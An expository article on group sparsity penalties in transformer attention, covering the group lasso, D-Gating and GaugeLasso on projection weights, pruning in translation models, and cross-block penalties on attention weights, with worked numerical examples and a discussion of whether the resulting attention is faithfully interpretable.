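# Group sparsity penalties on attention in transformers: what they do and whether they make attention interpretable

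## How attention works and what a group penalty is

A group sparsity penalty is an extra term in the objective that a machine-learning model minimises during training. It pushes whole groups of numbers to zero together, so that the finished model relies on only a few groups. Statisticians devised it to select variables in regression. Researchers have since applied it to attention, the operation that moves information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Some of them want to make attention easier to interpret by having each word draw on a few meaningful blocks of text, such as a phrase or a clause, and ignore the others. If training forces attention onto a few blocks, can people read the model's reasons from it?

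The hope that attention would make models interpretable goes back to *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models", because many of the patterns they inspected seemed related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains a model's output at all, and to follow that dispute it helps to know what an attention weight is.

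### One attention head, step by step

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head computes a new vector for each position by mixing in information from other positions. It does this with trained matrices called projection weights. W_Q turns each token's vector into a query, W_K turns it into a key, and W_V turns it into a value. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the new vector is the weighted sum of the values.

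Take the text "The tea is cold" and follow one head at the last token, "cold". Suppose that its query is (2, 1, 0, 0). The head multiplies this query with each token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products; the sum is the score. For "tea", with the key (2, 0, 0, 1), the score is 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×0 + 0×1 = 4. The head then divides every score by a number called the temperature, here 2, and applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the total of the exponentials:

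attention weight of token j = exp(score_j / temperature) / Σ_k exp(score_k / temperature)

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| tea | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 | (10, 0) |
| is | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 | (0, 0) |
| cold | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 | (0, 10) |

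The four weights sum to 1, as a query's weights always do. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to get its output: 0.58 × (10, 0) + 0.21 × (0, 10) = (5.8, 2.1). The new vector at "cold" comes mostly from the value of "tea". The token "is" receives 13 per cent of the attention but adds nothing to the output, because its value in this example is zero.

Temperature controls how concentrated the weights are. With the same scores, the weight on "tea" rises to 0.83 at a temperature of 1 and falls to 0.41 at 4. Vaswani and colleagues set the temperature to the square root of the key's length, which is 2 in the example, because longer keys produce larger scores. They suspected that very large scores make softmax's gradients almost vanish, which would stall training. No ordinary temperature makes a weight exactly zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always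 positive.

The exception is the causal mask, which sets the scores of all tokens after the current one to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero. A language model writes one token at a time, so during training it must not use later tokens. In the example, "tea" can draw only on "The" and itself, while "cold" comes last and can draw on every token.

Heads run in parallel. The original transformer had eight in each attention layer, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. The layer joins their outputs end to end, multiplies the result by another matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the vector already at that position. Layers are stacked, and after each round of attention a small feed-forward network processes every position separately. Stacking complicates reading attention because, from the second layer on, the vector at "tea" also contains information from other tokens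 that earlier heads mixed in. A single stack of six layers with eight heads each also produces 48 separate tables of weights for one short sentence. Current models produce far more, which is why people want to remove most of the entries.

### The lasso and the group lasso

Training adjusts a model's parameters w to reduce a loss f(w), which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. With a penalty, training minimises f(w) + λΩ(w) instead, where Ω(w) is some measure of the parameters' size and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the loss.

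In the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, Ω is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. This penalty makes some parameters exactly zero, so a statistician can drop the corresponding variables from the model. But one factor often occupies several parameters. A patient's blood group, for example, enters a regression as several yes-or-no variables. Yuan and Lin (2006) pointed out in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables* that the lasso often keeps more factors than necessary in such cases, because it treats each variable separately and may keep one while dropping another from the same factor.

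The group lasso removes or keeps the whole set. Sergey Bakin had proposed it in 1999, and Yuan and Lin developed it. Its penalty is the sum of the groups' Euclidean norms,

Ω(w) = Σ_g ‖w_g‖,

where w_g is the list of parameters in group g and the Euclidean norm ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Some papers write the same penalty as L2,1. If every group has one member, the group lasso is the lasso. If groups differ in size, Yuan and Lin multiply each norm by the square root of the number of members, so that large groups pay more.

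How a sum of norms produces exact zeros is easiest to see in the algorithm. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, describe a family of methods that alternate between two moves. The first is an ordinary gradient step, which lowers the loss. The second is a shrinkage step, which replaces each group by

max(0, 1 − μ/‖w_g‖) × w_g,

with a threshold μ equal to λ times the step size. Let the threshold be 1. The group (3, 4) has norm 5, so the step multiplies it by 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and gives (2.4, 3.2). The group (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5, which is below the threshold, and it becomes (0, 0). The table adds a lopsided group, (3, 0.4), and shows the same step for two other penalties.

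| Before the step | Group lasso | Lasso | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | (2, 3) | (1.5, 2) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.15, 0.2) |
| (3, 0.4) | (2.01, 0.27) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.2) |

The lasso sets the small number in the lopsided group to zero. The group lasso keeps it because the large number beside it lifts the group's norm above the threshold, and the penalty does not push individual numbers within a surviving group to zero. The squared penalty, known in statistics as ridge regression, halves every number at this setting and eliminates none, however often the step is repeated. This is because its pull towards zero is proportional to the group's magnitude and weakens as the group shrinks, whereas the pull of an unsquared norm stays constant until the group reaches zero.

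At the solution, a group is zero when the gradient of the loss with respect to that group has a norm of at most λ (times the size factor, where there is one). Making the group nonzero would then lower the loss no faster than it would raise the penalty. This criterion concerns only prediction, not whether the surviving groups make sense to a human reader. If they do, that must be because of how the groups were chosen.

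The shrinkage step produces the exact zeros, but many people who train neural networks skip it, adding the penalty to the loss and running an ordinary gradient method. Bach and colleagues warn that the plain version of this usually gives solutions that are not sparse. The unwanted groups become small but not zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which they are treated as zero. In addition, the standard theory assumes a convex loss, for which every local minimum is a global minimum. A transformer's loss is not convex, so which groups end up at zero may depend on where training started.

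### Where in attention the sparsity sits

Attention offers three places to impose sparsity, and they do quite different things.

One place to apply a group penalty is the projection weights W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. A group here might be a row or column of a matrix, or all the parameters of one head, and a group set to zero has no effect on any text the model processes. Duersch, Es-Sebbani and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal*, use the group lasso on these weights to make models smaller. On a polynomial division task, they cut the computation by a factor of 148 to 255 with no loss of accuracy. They wanted to save energy, and the smaller model's attention may be as spread out over the text as before.

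Another is the attention weights, the shares in the example above. The model computes these afresh for each text, so sparsity here means that "cold" draws on few tokens in this sentence and perhaps on different ones in the next. A natural group is the set of weights that fall on one block. Replacing softmax with a function that can output zeros is another way to get sparse weights, and it needs no penalty. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) studied one such function, sparsemax, in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*

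An edge is the connection between one query and one key in one head. A gate is a learned switch on an edge. When the gate is closed, no information passes from the key's token to the query's token through that head, whatever the attention scores are.

Papers use "sparse attention" for sparsity in projection weights, attention weights or gates, so the phrase alone doesn't identify which is meant. A result about projection weights does not carry over to attention weights, and neither kind of result shows what happens if gates close.

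Engineers also use the same phrase for block-sparse attention, a technique for speed. Ordinary attention compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. *SAS* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to cut the earlier text into blocks of equal length, score the blocks with a small auxiliary module, and compute attention only over the best few. In one of its set-ups, a query read 32 blocks of 64 tokens each, or 2,048 tokens, a sixteenth of a text of 32,768. This saves memory traffic as much as arithmetic. *SPLA* (Wang, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model producing text spends most of its time loading old keys and values. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of released models, combining compression with selection made a context of one million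 tokens feasible.

This work skips computation and does not claim to explain anything. Its blocks have a fixed length (four tokens in DeepSeek-V4, according to *COBS* (2026), a paper on block selection), so their boundaries can fall in the middle of a phrase. Earlier block selectors were trained to imitate the original model's attention weights. Li and colleagues instead trained theirs on the model's prediction loss, using the same models, selector design and training data. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, their version scored 6.0 to 7.7 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. This result is relevant to interpretation because it suggests that the blocks with the most attention are not always the ones that help the prediction most, although imperfect imitation may account for part of the gap.

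### Faithful and plausible explanations

A man who overslept arrives late at work and blames the traffic. His explanation is plausible because there is often traffic, and his colleagues accept it, but it isn't the real cause. If he had been late because he stopped to rescue a swan, that explanation would have been true, but few of them would have believed it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw this distinction for language models between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They think confusing the two is dangerous, and imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces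 the judge but is wrong about the model.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't establish that it is faithful, and neither can showing that it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

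Tests of faithfulness therefore alter the model or its input, for instance by deleting the highlighted words to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reviews these indirect tests and concludes that they rest on different assumptions, can disagree across tasks and models, and leave open how to measure faithfulness. It also compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The phrase-based explanations did best on most measures, but their agreement with human annotations traded off against their score on the deletion test. This is a reason for caution about attention on blocks too, because people are likely to find a phrase more sensible than scattered words whether or not the model relied on it.

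Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. But they think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" by design needs the same tests as any other, and they give attention as an example of a mechanism that was called interpretable before there was enough evidence. Attention trained with a group penalty needs these tests too, including in localist models, which are trained to use separate blocks of attention for separate concepts. A penalty can make the weights easier to read, but only an intervention on the model or its input can show that the output depended on them.

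## Group penalties on the projection weights

Most researchers who apply group penalties to transformers put them on the projection weights, because they can then delete the groups that reach zero and run a smaller model. Whether this makes attention easier to interpret depends on how removing parts of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O changes the attention weights. When a head's W_Q or W_K reaches zero, its attention spreads evenly across tokens instead of concentrating on a few.

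### What can form a group

In W_Q, W_K and W_V, each row corresponds to one input feature (one number in the vector at a position) and each column to one channel (one number in the query, key or value that the matrix produces). W_O has a row for each value channel. The way a penalty groups these weights determines which part of the attention layer is removed when all the weights in a group reach zero.

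| Group | What disappears when it is zero |
|---|---|
| A query-key channel: a column of W_Q and the matching column of W_K | One product in every score |
| A value channel: a column of W_V and the matching row of W_O | One number in what the head passes on; its attention weights stay the same |
| The rows of W_Q and W_K that read a set of input features | The influence of those features on the scores; the head can still copy them through W_V |
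| The same rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V | All influence of those features on the head |
| All of a head's W_Q, or all of its W_K | Every difference between the scores; the head averages the visible tokens |
| All of a head's W_V, or all of its W_O | The head's whole contribution |

Removing a single query-key channel can sharpen attention or flatten it. In "The tea is cold", the query at "cold" was (2, 1, 0, 0), and "tea" received 58 per cent of the attention. Without the second channel, the score of "is" falls from 1 to 0, the other scores don't change, and "tea" rises to 61 per cent. Without the first channel, "tea" and "cold" lose their entire scores, and "is" receives the most attention, at 35 per cent. The penalty removes the channel that contributes less to prediction, whether that sharpens attention or flattens it.

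*NeuroPrune* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2024) groups weights by input feature. It joins the W_Q, W_K and W_V of all heads in a layer side by side and treats each row of the joined matrix as a group, because a feature stops affecting the layer only when its row is zero in all three. Instead of the Euclidean norm, it uses the square root of the sum of absolute values, which also allows zeros inside a surviving row. In a BERT language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, some rows became sparse in W_Q and W_K but stayed dense in W_V. The layer still copied those features between tokens, but they had little effect on the attention weights. Dhurandhar and colleagues take this as a sign that attention may not be needed for those features.

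They also deleted whole heads by a separate rule, which keeps one head from each group with nearly the same parameters. Many of the deleted heads were important to the model's predictions, but they were removed because another head did the same job and the rule tends to keep heads that come later in a layer. A missing head is therefore not evidence that the model no longer does what that head did.

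### Zero scores make attention uniform

If a head's W_Q is zero, all its queries are zero, and if its W_K is zero, all its keys are. In both cases every score, the product of a query and a key, is zero. The exponential of zero is 1, so with n visible tokens softmax gives

attention weight of token j = exp(0) / Σ_k exp(0) = 1/n.

Each of the n visible tokens receives the same share, so attention entropy, which measures how spread out the shares are, is at its maximum of log2 n bits. In the example, "cold" would give 25 per cent to each of the four tokens, and the head's output would change from (5.8, 2.1) to (2.5, 2.5). The head now outputs the average of all visible values, which later layers can still use, for instance as a rough record of which words have occurred so far.

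A head is removed only if all of W_V or all of W_O is zero. If W_V is zero, there are no values to mix, and if W_O is zero, the mixture never reaches the rest of the model. In either case, the attention weights no longer affect the output, but the model may still compute them. A head whose W_O is zero can still give "tea" 58 per cent of its attention, so someone inspecting its attention weights would find a clear pattern even though the head has no effect on the output.

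This derivation assumes that the queries and keys come from the matrices alone, but some models add a trained constant (a bias) to each. If W_K is zero, all keys equal the key bias, so the scores are still the same for every token. If W_Q is zero but the query bias is not, every position has the same nonzero query, and the scores can still differ between keys. The group therefore has to include the query bias to make attention uniform. Attention can also remain non-uniform in models that add a distance term directly to the scores.

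Attention begins to spread well before the weights reach zero. Suppose that a query can see eight keys, four in the right block and four outside it, and that scores in the block are higher by 2 after division by the temperature. The block's share of the attention is

4e² / (4e² + 4) = 0.88.

Because an attention score multiplies W_Q and W_K, a penalty that halves W_Q halves this advantage, and one that halves both matrices cuts it to a quarter.

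| Score advantage of the block | Share of attention on the block |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | 50% |

The last row is what four keys out of eight receive when the head makes no distinction at all.

Researchers studying training stability have used this effect deliberately. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) proves that attention entropy cannot fall below a floor set by the size of the inputs and the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ, which is the most that this matrix can stretch any vector. The floor rises as the norm shrinks, so small query and key weights force attention to spread. Large weights allow attention to concentrate but do not force it to. According to *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (2024), the earlier paper recommended less peaked attention because training stalled when entropy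 was low. In the later paper's experiments, a stronger penalty on the spread of the eigenvalues of the query-key product raised attention entropy, and the model's predictions improved.

A model trained with such a penalty does not necessarily have flat attention, because shrinking the weights raises the prediction loss wherever sharp attention helps. The penalty may also remove a channel that was adding noise to the scores, as the second channel did in the example. But in these cases the concentration comes from the prediction loss, which would have favoured it without the penalty. The penalty itself does not favour concentration. This is a problem for the localist models, which are supported by a theorem that a strong enough penalty concentrates attention.

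### Why a head can get stuck at zero

Suppose W_Q and W_K are both zero for a head, and a training step changes them to εA and εB, where A and B are matrices of norm 1 and ε is a small number. The attention scores depend on the product of W_Q and W_K, so they grow with ε². The loss can therefore fall by no more than about cε², for some constant c, while the group lasso penalty rises by λ(‖εA‖ + ‖εB‖) = 2λε. For small enough ε, the penalty rises by more than the loss can fall.

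With c = 10 and a weak penalty of λ = 0.01, a step of ε = 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.00001 but raises the penalty by 0.00002, so the total rises. A step of ε = 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.001 and raises the penalty by 0.0002, so the total falls. The model would gain from using the head, but only once ε exceeds 0.002, a threshold that grows with λ. Ordinary training moves downhill, so it won't cross the initial rise from zero. Zero is thus a local minimum for any positive λ, provided that the rest of the model has settled at a minimum of its own.

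The general criterion for a zero group, a loss gradient with a norm of at most λ, gives the same answer. The gradient with respect to W_Q is proportional to W_K and vice versa, so when both are zero, both gradients vanish. If only W_Q is zero, its gradient depends on the nonzero W_K, and training may make the scores nonzero again. W_V and W_O also multiply each other, so they too stay at zero if both reach it.

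A head whose scores are zero may have been useless, or the penalty may have driven its scores to zero early in training, before it had learned anything that would have lowered the loss. We can't tell which from the zero scores alone. Delaying the penalty until the model predicts reasonably well reduces the risk of suppressing a head too early, but does not remove it.

### Getting to exact zero

Ordinary gradient descent rarely sets a group exactly to zero. It overshoots because the gradient of the group lasso penalty stays the same size as the group shrinks. For example, if a group is a single weight of 0.03, λ times the step size is 0.05, and the loss contributes no gradient, the first step takes the weight to −0.02. The next step takes it back to 0.03, and it alternates between these two values indefinitely. A smaller step size shrinks the oscillation but does not stop it.

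The shrinkage step, or proximal step, stops at zero instead of overshooting. It requires a different optimiser with its own settings, which has kept it out of most large training pipelines. The common alternative is pruning, or deleting every group whose norm ends up below a chosen cut-off.

Kolb, Bischl and Rügamer (2025), in *Differentiable Attention Sparsity via Structured d-Gating*, proposed a way to avoid both for attention. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, extended it to neural networks in general and supplied fuller proofs. D-Gating replaces each group of weights by a product of D factors, one of them a vector of the same size as the group and the others single numbers:

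w_g = ω_g × γ_g,1 × … × γ_g,D−1.

It then puts an ordinary squared penalty on the factors:

(λ/D) Σ_g (‖ω_g‖² + γ²_g,1 + … + γ²_g,D−1).

A squared penalty on the weights themselves never produces zeros, but a squared penalty on their factors does, because the model can split a group in many ways and training moves towards the split with the smallest penalty. When D is 2, splitting a group of norm 4 as 4 × 1 gives a penalty of (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 times λ, while 2 × 2 gives (4 + 4)/2 = 4 times λ. For a group of norm 9, the smallest penalty is 9 times λ, from 3 × 3. At its minimum, the smooth penalty on the factors therefore equals λ times the norm of the group, which is the group lasso penalty.

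With D factors, the smallest penalty over all ways of splitting w_g is ‖w_g‖^(2/D). Kolb and colleagues prove that multiplying out the factors at any local minimum of the D-Gating objective gives a local minimum of the loss plus λ Σ_g ‖w_g‖^(2/D). Conversely, splitting any local minimum of that second objective evenly into factors gives a local minimum of the first. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds a good minimum.

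Raising D above 2 increases the penalty on small groups and reduces it on large ones. At D = 4 the penalty is the square root of the group's norm, so a group of norm 0.01 has a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and a group of norm 4 has a penalty of 2 instead of 4. Kolb and colleagues recommend 3 or 4 factors, because using more brought no gain in their tests and made training less stable. Once all the factors of a group are zero, they stay at zero under gradient descent, for the same reason that a head's W_Q and W_K do when both are zero.

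The first test of D-Gating was a regression problem with a known answer. The problem had 40 groups of five variables, and only seven groups had real effects. Beyond a certain penalty strength, D-Gating with two factors gave the same solution as a specialised group lasso solver, while plain gradient descent on the group lasso ended far from it.

Their attention experiment used a 10.8-million-parameter version of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, with six layers of 12 heads. They trained it for 3,000 steps to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, with penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 100. They treated each of the 72 heads as a group and gated only W_V, which is enough to remove a head. Even with four factors, the gates added only 216 parameters. They counted a head as removed when its norm was below 0.00001.

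Plain optimisation of the group lasso removed no heads by this standard. At high penalties the largest and smallest head norms converged, so the penalty was shrinking all heads alike instead of removing some and keeping others. D-Gating removed more heads as the penalty grew. Kolb and colleagues then pruned the plain version's models to fixed levels between 5 and 95 per cent and kept the best result at each level. Even with this help for the plain version, D-Gating could remove far more heads before the predictions became much worse.

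A model with fewer heads is easier to inspect because it has fewer tables of attention weights to read. But the experiment measured accuracy, perplexity (a score for next-character prediction, where lower is better) and the number of heads left, not how the surviving heads distributed their attention. The method's name can also mislead, because its factors multiply trained weights and are the same for every text, so they are unrelated to gates on edges.

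### Penalising two matrices that multiply each other

Different weights can produce the same attention head. Multiplying a column of W_Q by 10 and dividing the matching column of W_K by 10 leaves every score unchanged, and W_V and W_O can be rescaled against each other in the same way. Physicists call this gauge freedom. It means that training can lower a penalty on W_Q alone without changing the head, by shrinking W_Q and growing W_K to compensate. Kolb and colleagues penalised W_V but not W_O, so in principle their penalty could be lowered the same way.

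Such rescaling leaves the product of the two norms unchanged, but Duersch and colleagues show that penalising the product instead is unstable. The penalty shrinks each norm at a rate proportional to the other, so the smaller norm shrinks faster. The table shows this for starting norms of 2 and 1, with a step size of 0.1 and no gradient from the loss.

| Step | Larger norm | Smaller norm | Ratio |
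|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 4.1 |

As the smaller norm approaches zero, the pull on the larger norm fades, and the larger norm levels off at about 1.7. Training has then neither kept the channel nor removed it. If the model relies on the channel, the side with the larger norm has to compensate for the other, and a slight change to the smaller side has a large effect on the output.

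Their method, GaugeLasso, adds the norms instead of multiplying them. The penalty for a channel with the two sides A and B is

λ_A‖A‖ + λ_B‖B‖.

The penalty now shrinks each side's norm at a constant rate, whatever the size of the other. With both λs equal to 1, norms of 2 and 1 give a penalty of 3, while two norms of 1.41 have the same product and give 2.83. Rescaling the two sides does not affect the model's predictions, so training can lower the penalty without raising the loss, and the two sides move into balance. At balance, the penalty is proportional to the square root of the product of the norms and ranks channels in the same order as the unstable penalty. GaugeLasso applies this to the factors already in attention, whereas D-Gating adds new factors to get the same effect.

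Duersch and colleagues derive an identity from this that gives the surviving norms a meaning. Define the utility of a group T as the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise without it. At any point where training has settled and T is not zero,

utility of T = λ‖T‖.

At a stationary point, the gradient of the loss must cancel the gradient of the penalty, so it equals −λT/‖T‖. Setting T to zero therefore raises the loss by λ‖T‖ to first order, which is the group's estimated utility. For example, a group with norm 3 and λ = 0.01 has an estimated utility of 0.03. The estimate ignores the curvature of the loss between T and zero, real training only approaches a stationary point, and groups that share parameters need a correction term. Even an accurate estimate measures a channel's average effect on the loss over the training data, and does not identify which tokens mattered for a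 particular answer.

Because the aim was to save computation, they set each λ according to the number of multiplications the group requires. They removed each query-key or value channel from all heads of a layer together, and other groups cover input features and the feed-forward network. They kept the number of heads fixed, although their list of possible groups includes the whole head. For that group, the penalty applies only to W_V and W_O, and W_Q and W_K are removed along with the head. This agrees with the derivation above, since a penalty on W_Q and W_K would leave an averaging head behind.

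In the standard set-up, compression starts only after the model's loss has dropped below a target, and the program then adjusts the penalty automatically to keep the loss near that target. It also periodically rebalances each pair of matrices and deletes the channels whose typical entry size has fallen below the learning rate.

The large reductions on polynomial division came from a model with eight layers. With the stricter of two loss targets, 18 of 25 runs succeeded, with a median reduction by a factor of 187. The successful models needed at most three of their eight attention layers. On English books read character by character, the method cut a 12-layer model's computation by a factor of 7.1, matching that of a smaller model that Duersch and colleagues had designed by hand. They also tried to reach equally small models without a penalty during training.

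| How they obtained the small model | Perplexity on books | Exact answers in polynomial division |
|---|---|---|
| GaugeLasso during training | 2.61 | All, in the 18 successful runs |
| The same final shape, trained afresh without a penalty | 2.64 | Under 1% in four of five runs, 80.5% in the fifth |
| Normal training, then pruning by the same utility measure | 3.19 | Removing one channel already raised the loss too far |
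| Hand-designed model of equal cost | 2.65 | No such model |

On books, the gain over the hand-designed model is small, and training took about 2.5 times as much computation. The poor results of pruning are more informative, because they indicate that a penalty during training changes how the model does the task rather than only removing parts it was not using. Anyone hoping to understand an existing model by training a sparse version would therefore have to check that the two work the same way.

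Compression also reduced training time by less than it reduced arithmetic. A hundred training steps took 28.3 seconds for the full 12-layer model and 11.9 seconds for the compressed one, so the compressed model was 2.4 times faster with 7.1 times less arithmetic. The hand-designed model with the same amount of arithmetic as the compressed one took 6.9 seconds, because it used fewer, larger operations. Duersch and colleagues trained all the models from scratch, and all were small by current standards.

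### Group lasso in translation models

Before these refinements, researchers used the plain group lasso with a cut-off. Behnke and Heafield (2021), in *Pruning Neural Machine Translation for Speed Using Group Lasso*, used it to delete rows, columns and whole heads from translation models that were already small and fast. They trained normally for 25,000 batches, because early training is fragile, and then with the penalty for another 250,000. They then deleted the rows and columns whose sum was below 0.00001 and finished training without the penalty.

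One English–German model had a 12-layer encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a one-layer decoder, which produces the translation. It lost 48 per cent of its attention connections and 63 per cent of its feed-forward connections, and ran 51 per cent faster. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 38.2 to 37.9.

The choice of groups strongly affected which heads survived. For Estonian–English, Behnke and Heafield compared two methods on a model with 64 heads. When each whole head was a group, 15 heads remained, and three encoder layers had none. When the groups were rows and columns, and a head was removed only after half of its connections had been pruned, 44 remained. The first model scored 29.8 BLEU and the second 30.4, against 31.5 without pruning. Behnke and Heafield attribute the heavier pruning in the first model to the factor that penalizes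 larger groups more.

The order was reversed in their entry to a 2021 competition for efficient translation. Penalising whole heads removed only 3 per cent of the attention in one of their models, while penalising rows and columns removed 68 per cent, even though the penalty was stronger than in the Estonian test. The two tests also differed in language, number of layers and length of training, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The reversal does show that a head's survival under a group lasso is an unreliable guide to whether a task needs it.

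Behnke and Heafield found that in a Spanish–English model, pruning removed more of the attention to the source sentence from the early decoder layers than from the later ones. They took this as a strong sign that the decoder attends to its own output first and to the source later. But they had replaced the decoder's attention to its own output with a simpler recurrent unit, so the pattern shows only that the early layers kept fewer connections to the source. They tested the pruned models for size, speed and translation quality, but did not examine which source words a given translation depended on.

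## Penalties on the attention weights themselves

A group penalty on W_Q and W_K tends to flatten attention. Researchers who want concentrated attention can penalise the attention weights directly, but the lasso and the group lasso don't work for this because a query's attention weights always sum to 1. They have had to use other penalties, or replace softmax with a function that can output zeros.

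### Why the group lasso does not select blocks

The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute values. Softmax makes the attention weights for each query nonnegative and sum to 1, so the penalty is the same whether the head attends to one token or a thousand. Its gradient is therefore zero, and it has no effect on training.

The group lasso does vary, but not in the way one would want. Divide the tokens into blocks of m tokens each. Let a_g be the list of weights on block g, and let M_g be the block mass, which is the sum of those weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of m non-negative numbers is at most √m times their Euclidean norm, with equality only when the numbers are all the same. So

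‖a_g‖ ≥ M_g / √m,

and adding this up over all blocks gives

Σ_g ‖a_g‖ ≥ Σ_g M_g / √m = 1/√m,

because the block masses sum to 1. The penalty reaches this minimum whenever the weights are even within each block, however the mass is divided between the blocks. With eight tokens in two blocks of four, the minimum is 1/√4 = 0.5.

| Attention pattern | Norm of block 1 | Norm of block 2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
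| Even over all eight tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% on block 1, 10% on block 2, even within each | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Even over block 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All on one token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on one token in each block | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The penalty discourages a head from singling out tokens within a block, but it does not depend on how many blocks the head uses. Attention weights sum to one, so any weight removed from one block moves to others, where it raises the penalty by as much as its removal lowered it. Regression parameters have no such constraint, so setting a group of them to zero lowers the total penalty.

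When blocks differ in length, the penalty also favours longer blocks, whatever they contain. With one block of two tokens and one of six, the penalty is 0.71 for even attention over the short block and 0.41 for even attention over the long one. Yuan and Lin's size factor, which multiplies each norm by the square root of the block's length, removes this bias, but then the minimum penalty is 1 however attention is divided between the blocks. Pooling several queries into one group doesn't help either, since their weights also have a fixed total.

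To select blocks, a penalty must grow more slowly than a block's attention mass. Taking the square root of each block's norm is enough. The penalty is then 2 × √0.25 = 1 when attention is spread evenly over both blocks, and √0.5 = 0.71 when it is spread evenly over one. D-Gating with four factors applies this penalty to projection weights. On attention weights, it would favour a single block, though not any particular one.

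### Penalising attention to other blocks

The localist models use a penalty that does specify the block. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, multiplies each attention weight by the distance between the query's block and the key's block, and adds up the products over all layers, heads, queries and keys. For one query in one head, the penalty is

P = Σ_j a_j d_j,

where a_j is the weight on token j and d_j is the distance to its block. The distance is 0 within the query's own block and increases for blocks further away. If every other block counts as distance 1, P is the cross-block mass, the share of attention that leaves the block. In general, P is the average distance over which the query attends, which we can also write as d̄.

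To see what this does in training, we need its gradient with respect to a score. Let s_j be the score of token j after division by the temperature. Raising s_j increases the weight on j and takes weight from every other token in proportion to what it has:

∂a_k/∂s_j = a_k(δ_jk − a_j),

where δ_jk is 1 if j and k are the same token and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by d_k and summing over k gives

∂P/∂s_j = a_j d_j − a_j Σ_k a_k d_k = a_j(d_j − d̄).

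*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) gives the same expression with any list of numbers in place of the distances. Gradient descent lowers the score of every token further away than the average and raises the others. Suppose that "The tea is cold" has two blocks, "The tea" and "is cold". With the attention of "cold" from the earlier example, the average distance is 0.66.

| Token | Distance | Attention weight | Gradient on its score |
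|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| tea | 1 | 0.58 | +0.20 |
| is | 0 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| cold | 0 | 0.21 | −0.14 |

The penalty most strongly lowers the score of "tea", the token that the head was using, and most strongly raises the score of "cold" itself. A query's own token is always in its own block, so a head can bring the penalty to almost zero by making each token attend only to itself. For the first token of each block, this is the only way, because the causal mask hides the rest of its block. Such a head moves no information between tokens, so a reader cannot learn from its attention how the model combined the words, even though that attention is as concentrated as possible and stays entirely within the block.

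The cross-block penalty differs from group sparsity because it always favours the block that "cold" is in, even if the relevant words are elsewhere. Group sparsity would let "cold" attend to any one block, including "The tea".

If every layer satisfied the penalty completely, no information could cross a block boundary at any depth, and the model would have to predict each word from the current block alone. Diederich's schedules avoid this by making the penalty weaker in early layers:

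λ(ℓ) = λ_max × (ℓ/L)^β,

where ℓ is the layer's number, counted from 0, and β sets how late the penalty sets in. In the experiments on GPT-2, a 12-layer language model whose results come later, L is 11, so that the last layer gets the full penalty. At layer 6 the penalty has 55 per cent of its final strength if β is 1, and 5 per cent if β is 5. The early layers can then carry information across blocks before the later ones restrict attention.

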